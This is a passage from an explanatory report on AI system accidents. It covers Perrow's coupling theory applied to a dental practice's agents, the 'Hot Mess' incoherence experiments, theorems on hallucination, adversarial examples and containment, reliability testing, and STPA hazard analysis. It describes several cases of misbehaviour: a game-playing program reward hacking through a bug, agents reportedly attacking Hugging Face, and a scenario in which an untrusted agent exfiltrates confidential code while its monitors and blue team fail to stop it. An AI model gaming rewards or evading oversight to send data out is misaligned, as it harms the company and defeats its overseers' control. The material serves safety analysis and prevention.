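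Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that people usually knew of the hazards behind the great technological disasters and did not act, because of deadlines, money or a culture that discouraged bad news. They call it a misconception that these disasters were freak interactions nobody could have foreseen. They see the same conditions in AI companies that reward releases and give safety reviewers no power to stop them. If they are right, many of the AI disasters that people later blame on complexity will have been preventable. They still don't expect any set of measures to remove the risk completely.

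### Tight coupling

How tightly an AI system is coupled depends largely on what people connect it to. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) gives the example of face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with that if officers checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to do either.

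Dietterich concluded that people should use AI in high-risk work only where the organisation around it can achieve high reliability, which La Porte and his colleagues had studied on aircraft carriers. This rule does not help an organisation that has already put the software where nobody can check it.

Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that determine whether a person can intervene in time: the delay before an output takes effect, how much of the system's state people can see, how closely they watch, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. The practice's chatbot and its group of agents differ on all four, assuming the agents hold real credentials (the passwords and keys that let software act on an account).

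| | Chatbot answering a patient's question | Agents with the practice's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Minutes or hours, while the patient decides what to do | Seconds |
| **Visibility** | The whole answer | The final changes, but perhaps not the messages between agents |
| **Attention** | The patient reads each answer | Someone looks through the logs once a week |
| **Correction** | The patient can ask the dentist | Staff can restore the calendar but can't recall every email or payment |

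The patient is a weak check, because someone who could tell that the answer was wrong might not have needed to ask. But a wrong answer reaches only one person, who may not act on it, whereas a wrong calendar entry becomes an input to two other agents before anyone sees it.

Maas made a similar exception for decisions that pass through slow human institutions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but courts act slowly enough that officials could look for errors or statistical discrepancies. He worried most about high-frequency trading, cyberspace and the battlefield, where the slower side loses and there is no time for review. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) likewise warns that automation in weapons can remove the slack people need to deal with the unexpected.

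Williams and Yampolskiy also propose scoring an AI system's coupling and complexity from 1 to 5 each, and using the scores to rate its risk of a system accident. They admit that the distinction between simple and complex interactions is subjective, since a process that baffles a new operator may become predictable with experience. The scores could help a company compare two designs, but they don't show how often accidents would occur.

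### One flaw in many places

Perrow's chart describes coupling between the parts of one system. AI also connects otherwise unrelated systems when they use the same model. If a thousand separate dental practices use one model, an input that causes an error at one practice will probably cause an error at the others.

Ordinary software already fails in this way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* recounts that when eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line in 2007, a single software fault disabled their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications. The fault affected all eight aircraft, so none could serve as a backup for the others. Kroll and colleagues describe a faulty update to a widely used security program that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets.

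Neither event involved AI or required a mysterious interaction to start it. They were common-cause failures, closer to Downer's epistemic accidents, in which every copy of a design contains the same mistaken assumption. An AI model can have a very large number of copies. Bianchi and colleagues observe that few people can obtain a nuclear reactor, whereas anyone can download many AI models, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world. If prevention depends on careful organisations, every one of those users would have to be one.

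The same flaw can also disable a safeguard. Suppose the practice has a second model check every action of the first. If the checker misses one bad action in a hundred, only 1% of bad actions get through. But if it is a copy of the first model and shares half its blind spots, about half get through. Dietterich therefore recommended building AI systems from several different models, and Maas wanted regulators to encourage variety. Such variety may be harder to achieve now than in 2018. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable.

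One advantage of a shared model is that if the company runs it centrally, a single correction reaches all thousand practices, including those where nothing has gone wrong yet. Users who have downloaded their own copies must install the correction themselves.

### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Hägele and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried to measure how AI models fail. One long-standing fear is that a capable system will pursue the wrong goal consistently and well. It could instead be a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal.

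They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the paper's term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

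The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and responded to questions about AI risk. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Runs longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, although both groups succeeded about equally often.

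Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

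The researchers infer from this that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, prevention should include ways to catch random errors. In their tests, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

The inference is open to doubt, and the arithmetic of the software tasks shows one reason. Suppose an agent's code passes a particular test in a share *p* of its runs. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average score is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they come to 1 − p, the failure rate. The share that comes from variance is

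p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that passes nine runs in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, so its one failure counts as mostly incoherent even if it was pursuing a harmful goal in that run. An agent that failed every run, each time in a different way, would score zero, as if it were perfectly consistent. The multiple-choice measure is better in this respect because it can distinguish a model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer from one that chooses among the wrong answers at random.

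RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between this technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. He also argues that the experiments could not justify conclusions about future AI, whichever way they came out. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results also fit a plausible explanation unrelated to the models tested. A third response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

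A weaker objection came from a reader commenting on RobertM's post, who asked how AI agents could be growing more incoherent while companies were getting them to work coherently for longer and longer. Both can happen because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.05, but the share from variance rises from 25% to 60%.

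The experiments support less of Perrow's theory than the phrase "industrial accidents" suggests. Each one tested a single model on a single task, with no other agents and nothing tightly coupled to it. They support the premise that components fail unpredictably, which Perrow took for granted, but they didn't test whether those failures spread. They are relevant to shared models, though. Inconsistent errors would affect different dental practices on different days, and a second attempt would often succeed, whereas a consistent error makes every copy fail on the same input, and trying again doesn't help.

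### Stopping, replaying and slowing down

A company can halt most AI agents between steps, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. The company can also copy the model and repeat the task, changing one condition at a time, which investigators could not do with the accident at Three Mile Island. Hägele and colleagues, for example, collected 320 answers to each question for their test of averaging.

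These advantages apply to the model more than to its surroundings. The practice can run its scheduling agent again, but the patients have already read the emails. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging many attempts is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because its actions usually can't be undone. Stopping an agent may also do harm. Williams and Yampolskiy rate a system as hard to correct if its work has to continue and nothing else can do it.

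Maas thought AI was more adaptable than a nuclear plant, and that regulators and companies could therefore reduce its coupling or opacity, or limit its speed and independence outside the conditions it was designed for. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for a car that a language model helps control, so that the driver must approve an operation before the car performs it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the causes Maas lists as places to intervene. Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, notes that millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, and Newport blames how recklessly OpenAI had set up its experiments.

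If companies can choose how tightly to couple AI systems, system accidents in AI are less inevitable than Perrow's theory would suggest for a technology that requires tight coupling. But companies have reasons to choose tight coupling, as Babcock & Wilcox did when it designed a reactor that could keep running without its turbine. An agent that asks permission for every step, for example, saves its owner little time. Maas expected competition to strengthen these incentives.

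A confirmation screen also works only if someone thinks before pressing the button. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after a fault in the system that distinguishes friend from foe. Maas notes that operators can come to approve such a system's requests out of habit, even when the requests are wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road after neither its software nor its safety driver recognised her in time. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of the situation when they aren't in control, and that companies then blame them for failing at a job few could do.

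Technical safeguards also carry risks. Maas warns that automatic monitors and fail-safes add parts that can fail silently or react in unexpected ways. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of software that explains an AI system's failures to its operators. Such explanations can help, but a confident wrong one may be worse than a plain alarm, just as two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

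### Weak points that a search can find

The larger difference makes AI systems more prone to such accidents. In Perrow's accidents, valves stick and people misread instruments, but these faults don't tend towards the most harmful combinations. Many AI systems learn by searching for whatever earns a high score. If a weak point in the system's surroundings leads to a higher score, the search may find it, even if a random fault would be very unlikely to hit it.

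Designers often multiply the small failure chances of separate safeguards to get a tiny chance that all will fail. That calculation assumes that nothing is looking for gaps in the safeguards, so it doesn't hold for a system that gets feedback from each attempt. A combination lock with six wheels of ten digits shows how much feedback matters. A random setting opens it one time in a million, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, someone who listens needs at most 60 tries.

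Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained an AI system against disturbances chosen by an adversary instead of random ones. This exposed failures that the system would almost never have encountered by chance. A system can therefore do well in tests with random disturbances and still have catastrophic weaknesses. Testers can use the same kind of adversarial search before release to help prevent accidents.

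In reward hacking, the AI system itself searches for and finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In a 2018 case that Williams and Yampolskiy recount, a program trained to maximise its score in a video game stopped progressing through the game and made a series of apparently random moves. The moves exploited a bug that rapidly raised its score. An observer who didn't see the score might have thought the program was behaving incoherently. The program didn't need a concept of cheating to do this, because it was doing what its training had rewarded.

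Williams and Yampolskiy found few such cases. Of 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database, eight involved some malicious intent, and the AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in only two. These were a game-playing system that used a bug to overpower human players, and the Wikipedia bots. But the systems of 2021 were far less able to search for weaknesses than agents that can write and run their own programs.

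Hägele and colleagues recognise the same gap in their evidence. They believe their tasks specified the right goals. They worry that when designers reward the wrong thing, this mistake will cause most of the error as models improve, because more capable models will pursue the reward more accurately. Their argument for expecting accidents therefore doesn't extend to reward hacking, which they recommend studying further.

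Complexity and coupling still matter when a search causes the failure. A complex system has more weak points for the search to find, and a tightly coupled one leaves less time to respond. But if engineers fix one bug in a game and leave the reward unchanged, further training may lead the program to another bug, whereas replacing a plant's sticking valve doesn't start a search for other ways to lose coolant. The engineers also have to correct the reward or watch for signs that the program is exploiting it. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest a tripwire that switches the system off when its score is much higher than expected. This would catch the 2018 program but miss one whose exploit raised its score only to the level of a good player.

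## What mathematics shows about ruling out AI failures

Some computer scientists have sought a more rigorous basis than Perrow's judgements about complexity and coupling, and have published theorems that seem to show that certain AI failures are unavoidable, whatever engineers do. But each theorem relies on assumptions, and some show only that nobody can prove a system safe, even though the system might never fail.

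### False statements from calibrated models

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some models must hallucinate at a rate that one can estimate from their training data. Their theorem concerns models that have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. Learning to predict well tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to pieces of information match how often they appear in real text. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance.

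The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a named woman had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala made the setting easy for the model by assuming that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the world never changes. They also assumed that possible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely than another.

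The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone draws facts at random, the share of draws whose fact appeared only once is close to the chance that the next draw will produce a new fact. So if a fifth of the lunches in the training data appear exactly once, about a fifth of future lunch reports will describe lunches that aren't in the data. A calibrated model therefore has to assign at least about that much probability to lunches it has never seen. Almost all conceivable lunches never happened, and the model cannot distinguish them from the unseen ones that did, so about a fifth of its statements about lunch will be false.

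In the simplest version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (T/F) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n, C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and T/F is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. Suppose there are a million documents, M is 20%, C is 2%, and there is one true statement for every 100,000 possible false ones. The bound is then 20% − 2% − 0.3% − 0.7% = 17%.

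If C were 25%, the bound would fall below zero and rule nothing out. Kalai and Vempala say their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Companies train models further after pretraining, which can reduce false statements while making calibration worse. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data or follow from rules, such as arithmetic. References to published articles usually appear in many documents, so when models invent references, the cause must be something else.

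Later work suggests that the bound is less suited to predicting actual error rates. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship experimentally and found that its coefficients varied greatly with the model and the data, so the paper draws only qualitative conclusions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound depends heavily on the assumption that unseen facts are equally probable. Without that assumption, one of the subtracted terms grows with the number of documents, and the bound becomes uninformative for a large enough collection. The paper adds further lower bounds to complement the original.

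### A model that can decline to answer

Two years later, Kalai and Vempala returned to the question with colleagues at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), they wrote that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. It isn't calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

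The theorem also extends to models that respond to questions and may say "I don't know". Birthdays show why the extension matters. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term of the earlier formula would be 300/364, or 82%, which makes the bound useless. In the new version, that term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, and there are 100 million examples, a calibrated base model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

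Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist through later training because developers grade models as schools grade multiple-choice exams. A wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

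The proposed remedy is to state a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so it should answer.

However, abstaining makes a system less useful. The dental practice's agent could ask the receptionist which Dr Shah she means instead of guessing. If it asked about every appointment, it would never cancel the wrong one, but it would save her little work. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds a general trade-off of this kind: for many languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So engineers can make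 false answers rarer if they accept more missing answers, and they can decide how many to accept based on how serious a mistake would be.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that no language model of any design can be free of hallucination. They represent the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. They ask whether any training procedure can produce a perfect model for every such function a computer could calculate.

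The proof is a version of the argument by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, including every stage of their training, and list all the questions. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on down the diagonal:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
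|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list now has at least one wrong answer. Choosing the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models reached so far makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system that deals with open-ended domains.

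The mathematics is sound, but the proof constructs this "truth" after the models' answers are fixed, as a function chosen to differ from them. The function need not resemble anything a model is really asked about, such as chemistry or a dentist's calendar. By the same definition, a pocket calculator hallucinates, because there is some function it does not compute. A model that would be wrong about some conceivable truth need not be wrong about the actual one, so the proof does not show that real models must hallucinate. Xu and colleagues conclude that they must, on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one.

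Arguments that failure is inevitable have better support for particular tasks. Listing every string of n letters made from A and B takes 2^n steps, which for n = 50 is more than a thousand trillion. A model whose computing time grows more slowly than 2^n can't do this for large n, though it could recognise such a request and refuse.

Strictly applied, the definition would also count "I don't know" as a hallucination, since it isn't the one correct output. Yet Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that the theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a search engine or a database. That exception covers much of what AI agents do.

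*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. The list of possible questions is infinite, but people ask some more often than others. Whatever the pattern, some finite part of the list contains 99.99% of what they will ask, and the theorem allows a model to answer any finite part correctly. All the model's errors could then be on questions that almost nobody asks. The diagonal argument doesn't settle whether a company could collect enough correct answers to achieve this in practice.

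### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, puts it in the wrong one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues give an example in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), where small changes to a photograph of an ox led a classifier to label it a traffic light. Researchers had proposed many defences, but others had quickly broken most of them. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether any classifier could be immune to such changes.

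The proof treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. It is easiest to follow when the points lie on a sphere of radius 1. If a category covers no more than half of the sphere, the region outside it covers at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality, a classical result, widening that outside region by a small distance ε in every direction makes it at least as large as a hemisphere widened by the same distance.

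On an ordinary globe, widening the southern hemisphere by a tenth of the radius increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same widening increases its share to at least 99.6%, because nearly all of the surface lies close to any equator. Almost every point in the category is therefore within a tenth of a radius of a point outside it, so an attacker can take it out of the category by moving it no farther than that.

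This assumes that the images of a category are spread evenly. To allow for clustering, the theorem includes a factor V, which compares the density of the images at their most crowded point with an even spread. The share of images that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a shift of at most ε is no less than

1 − 0.63 × V × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the share is at least 99.6% if V is 1 and 95.8% if V is 10. If V is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

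Photographs are far from evenly spread among possible images, since neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other and most arrangements of pixels look like static. Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect on enlarged handwritten digits and small colour photographs, two sets of images with about 3,000 dimensions and ten categories each. Classifiers of the photographs were much easier to fool, even after training on adversarial examples. Enlarging the digits did not affect the theoretical limit once the permitted change grew in proportion. So the number of dimensions matters less than how varied the images are.

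Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate V for them. Shafahi and colleagues therefore called the question in their title ill-posed, though they suspected that the limits for complicated images are worse than people imagine. The theorem covers every classifier that must label every image, which would include a person sorting photographs. If tiny changes don't mislead people doing this, real photographs must be clustered enough for a robust classifier to exist. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that may answer "I don't know", although an attacker could then push images into that category and make the classifier less useful.

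A related inequality does not depend on how photographs cluster. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies it to random noise. Suppose noise shifts each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture by about one unit, which moves the picture by about 55 units in total. If the classifier gets 1% of such noisy pictures wrong, at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within 2.3 units of an error. If engineers cut the error rate to one in a billion, half are still within 6 units of an error. Accidental errors would then be ten million times rarer, but an attacker looking for one would still have only a short distance to cover.

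Theorists have extended these proofs from images to networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, a type commonly used to process images, at any fixed depth and any width. But the proof covers networks with random parameters, not the trained networks that companies use.

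### Why no test can sort all programs

Other theorems concern whether anyone could check an AI system before running it. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can always sort them correctly. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

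Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that people could not reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than themselves. They relied on Turing and Church's proof that no test can determine, for every program, whether it stops. For any program, someone could build a second one that runs the first in isolation and does something harmful if and only if the first stops. A perfect test for whether a program will harm people would therefore also reveal whether any given program stops, so no such test can exist.

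The proof rules out a test that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the contradiction. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may still solve the stopping problem for some inputs. An inspector could also approve only programs that she can prove safe, which would exclude every dangerous program but also some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that a finite set of rules will always leave some safe programs uncertified.

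No procedure can decide for every program whether it works, but that doesn't prevent a mathematician from proving that a particular program does. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) gives the example of Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists.

Specific cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, and an example in the containment paper now illustrates this better than it illustrates the paper's own argument. Alfonseca and colleagues discussed "busy beavers", very simple theoretical computers that do as much as possible before stopping. They reported that nobody had proved whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states ever stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) resolved these cases with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest-running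 machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem of deciding whether any given machine stops remains undecidable.

Engineers also choose which programs to build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They propose building systems from operations already proved to meet it, so that the proof comes with the design. The dental practice could apply this idea on a small scale by having a short program count cancellations and enforce the approval rule. An engineer can prove that the count never passes three without approval, even if no one can understand the model behind it.

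Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that proofs about restricted programs are possible, and that engineers use them for tasks such as train scheduling. They argued that a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the whole world, and that restricting it would defeat the purpose of building it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a related case about AI agents. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds Gödel's theorem, which implies that any fixed system of proof leaves some truths unprovable, including some about particular programs.

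The disagreement is therefore about how far engineers can restrict a system while keeping it useful. Undecidability doesn't settle that, and it applies strictly only to machines with unlimited memory. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* agrees with earlier work that exact evaluation is possible for models with inputs of fixed length. Testing every input would still be impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 different inputs of 1,000 words. For systems like today's, the practical obstacles are the number of cases and the difficulty of defining harm precisely, rather than a theorem of logic.

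These results don't imply that any particular AI will do harm. A program that only prints the date once a day is harmless, even though no general method can decide, for every program, whether it is harmless.

### What clean tests can establish

If engineers can't prove a system safe, they can run it many times and count the failures. Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim. By the earlier formula for independent uses, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one trial fails. Values of p that make a clean record less likely than 5% are hard to believe after such a record. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

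p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a hundred trials. To claim a rate below one in ten million, she needs 30 million clean trials. If one trial fails, she needs about 47 million in all.

Even a good system may not pass. If its true failure rate is one in 100 million, ten times better than the claim, it has an e^(−0.3), or 74%, chance of completing 30 million trials without a failure. About a quarter of such systems would fail at least once and need more trials.

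The company behind the dental agent handles a million tasks a day, so it could record 30 million in a month. Each one must also be checked to establish that it went right. At a minute per task, this would take one person about 250 working years. Automatic checks are faster, but a checker with the same weaknesses as the agent may find no failures only because it missed them.

For systems that could kill many people, engineers have aimed for far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines the problem of measuring such low rates. A common target for aircraft systems was one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, to demonstrate that rate, a single copy would have to run for three billion hours without failing. That is about 340,000 years, or about 340 years for a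 thousand copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid this by having several teams write the software separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The reliability claimed for this method comes from multiplying the versions' failure rates, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Earlier experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Showing that a particular set of versions fails independently, to the precision required, would take about as much testing as verifying the original claim.

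Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, did the same arithmetic for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, about 1.09 people were dying per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so fleets can produce useful evidence about those far sooner.

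These calculations are optimistic in some respects. They assume that the system doesn't change during the test, but companies update AI models often, and evidence about an old version may not hold for the new one. They also assume that trials resemble real use. If a hospital buys the dental agent, the agent's clean record with dentists is weak evidence of how it will perform in operating theatres. Random trials also don't show how the agent will fare against someone deliberately searching for weak points.

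The rule of three requires so many trials because it relies only on test results and ignores everything else engineers know about the system. Engineers can do better by examining how the system works. For the cap on cancellations, a proof of a few lines supports a stronger claim than 30 million trials would. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, as attackers do, though a search that finds none doesn't give a percentage for how often the system fails.

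### Certain failure and missing proof

Of these results, only the bound for calibrated models shows that a kind of system people build will fail at a substantial rate, and it covers only base models and arbitrary facts. The geometric theorems also prove that errors exist, but only if the images are spread out enough or the classifier already makes some mistakes on noisy images, and someone would have to check those conditions. The diagonal argument proves that every model would fail at some conceivable task, but it may not be a task anyone wants done.

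Undecidability and the rule of three would apply even to a system that never made a mistake, so neither predicts failure. Rice's theorem would still rule out a general test able to recognise every such system, and after a million trials without a failure, an engineer could still claim only that the system fails less than three times in a million.

Proofs that a system will make errors also show what causes them, and designers can often change those causes. A developer can let a model abstain or look up facts that were rare in its training data, and can keep a classifier from acting alone on an image that someone may have altered. Where the only problem is a missing proof, more evidence or a simpler design can reduce the uncertainty. None of these theorems sets a minimum failure rate above zero for an agent that is allowed to ask for help and whose actions have hard limits.

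## How far prevention lowers failure rates

If no theorem sets a minimum failure rate for a well-designed AI agent, people have to measure how low the rate can go. Researchers have measured the effects of prevention in operating theatres, on city streets and in AI models. Some found that failures fell by more than 90%, while one large study found no clear effect. The results depend heavily on what researchers counted and what they compared it with.

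### Where prevention can act

A preventive measure can remove a hazard, make the resulting failure rarer, block its path to harm, or limit the damage. Suppose the receptionist at the dental practice tells the agent to clear Dr Shah's day 20 times a year, and the agent picks the wrong Dr Shah 10% of the time. She catches half of these mistakes, and each of the others cancels 12 appointments. The expected number of patients who wrongly lose an appointment each year is

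20 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 12 = 12

If the agent asked for a first name whenever it was unsure, its error rate might fall to 2%, and the number of patients affected each year to 2.4. A more careful check that caught 90% of the mistakes would also lower it to 2.4. A limit of three cancellations at a time would lower it to 3. With all three measures, the number would be 0.12, or about one patient every eight years. Giving the two dentists different names in the calendar would remove the hazard and make the other measures unnecessary for this mistake.

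The multiplication assumes that the measures don't weaken one another. A receptionist who knows that the agent asks about unclear names may stop checking its work.

With only the limit of three, a wrong batch of cancellations would still reach patients as often as before, once a year, but it would do a quarter of the harm.

Removing the hazard isn't always possible. A model's knowledge of chemistry may help both a student and a poisoner, and removing it would take away much of what the student needs. A company that kept the knowledge would have to rely on the other kinds of prevention.

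### Finding hazards in advance

Engineers first have to know which hazards they face. Nancy Leveson, one of the MIT engineers who criticised Perrow's theory, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find them. Engineers using STPA look for inadequate control as well as broken parts, so they can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed, such as the dental agents that cancelled the anaesthetic because the calendar looked empty. The method has been used in aviation, rail, car manufacturing and defence.

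In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried STPA on a scenario from an earlier paper about AI safeguards. In the scenario, a company developing advanced AI lets an agent run experiments on its confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the agent.

The analysis has four stages. In the first, the analyst lists the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius focused on the loss of intellectual property and on one hazard, that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing the hazard gives a rule for the system, that the agent must not send such data to outsiders.

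In the second stage, the analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, what commands each controller can give, and what feedback it receives. Mylius's map includes the agent, the software that monitors it, a human auditor, and a "blue team" of staff who maintain the safeguards and can shut the agent down.

In the third stage of STPA, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. These apply equally well to a command at the dental practice.

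| | Blue team shuts the agent down | Receptionist approves a batch of cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The agent keeps running while it sends data out | Patients arrive to see a dentist who is ill |
| **Given wrongly** | The team stops an agent that has sent nothing out | She approves the batch for the wrong Dr Shah |
| **Given at the wrong time** | The team delays after an attempt to send data out | She approves it after patients have left home |
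| **Lasts the wrong time** | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem | Her approval also covers later batches |

In the fourth stage, the analyst works out why someone might act in one of these ways. Mylius's scenario for the delayed shutdown has the blue team detect an attempt to send data out while the company is rushing to finish an important project. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The agent keeps running and succeeds in sending the data out.

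The company could prevent this by authorising the security staff to stop the agent without anyone else's agreement. Better detection software wouldn't help, because the team has already detected the attempt. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often know about a hazard and fail to act on it.

The evidence that STPA reduces failures is thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, without comparing teams that used STPA with teams that didn't. Mylius says that other systematic methods might find the same problems. His own analysis used a published scenario, so it doesn't show what the method would find inside a real AI company.

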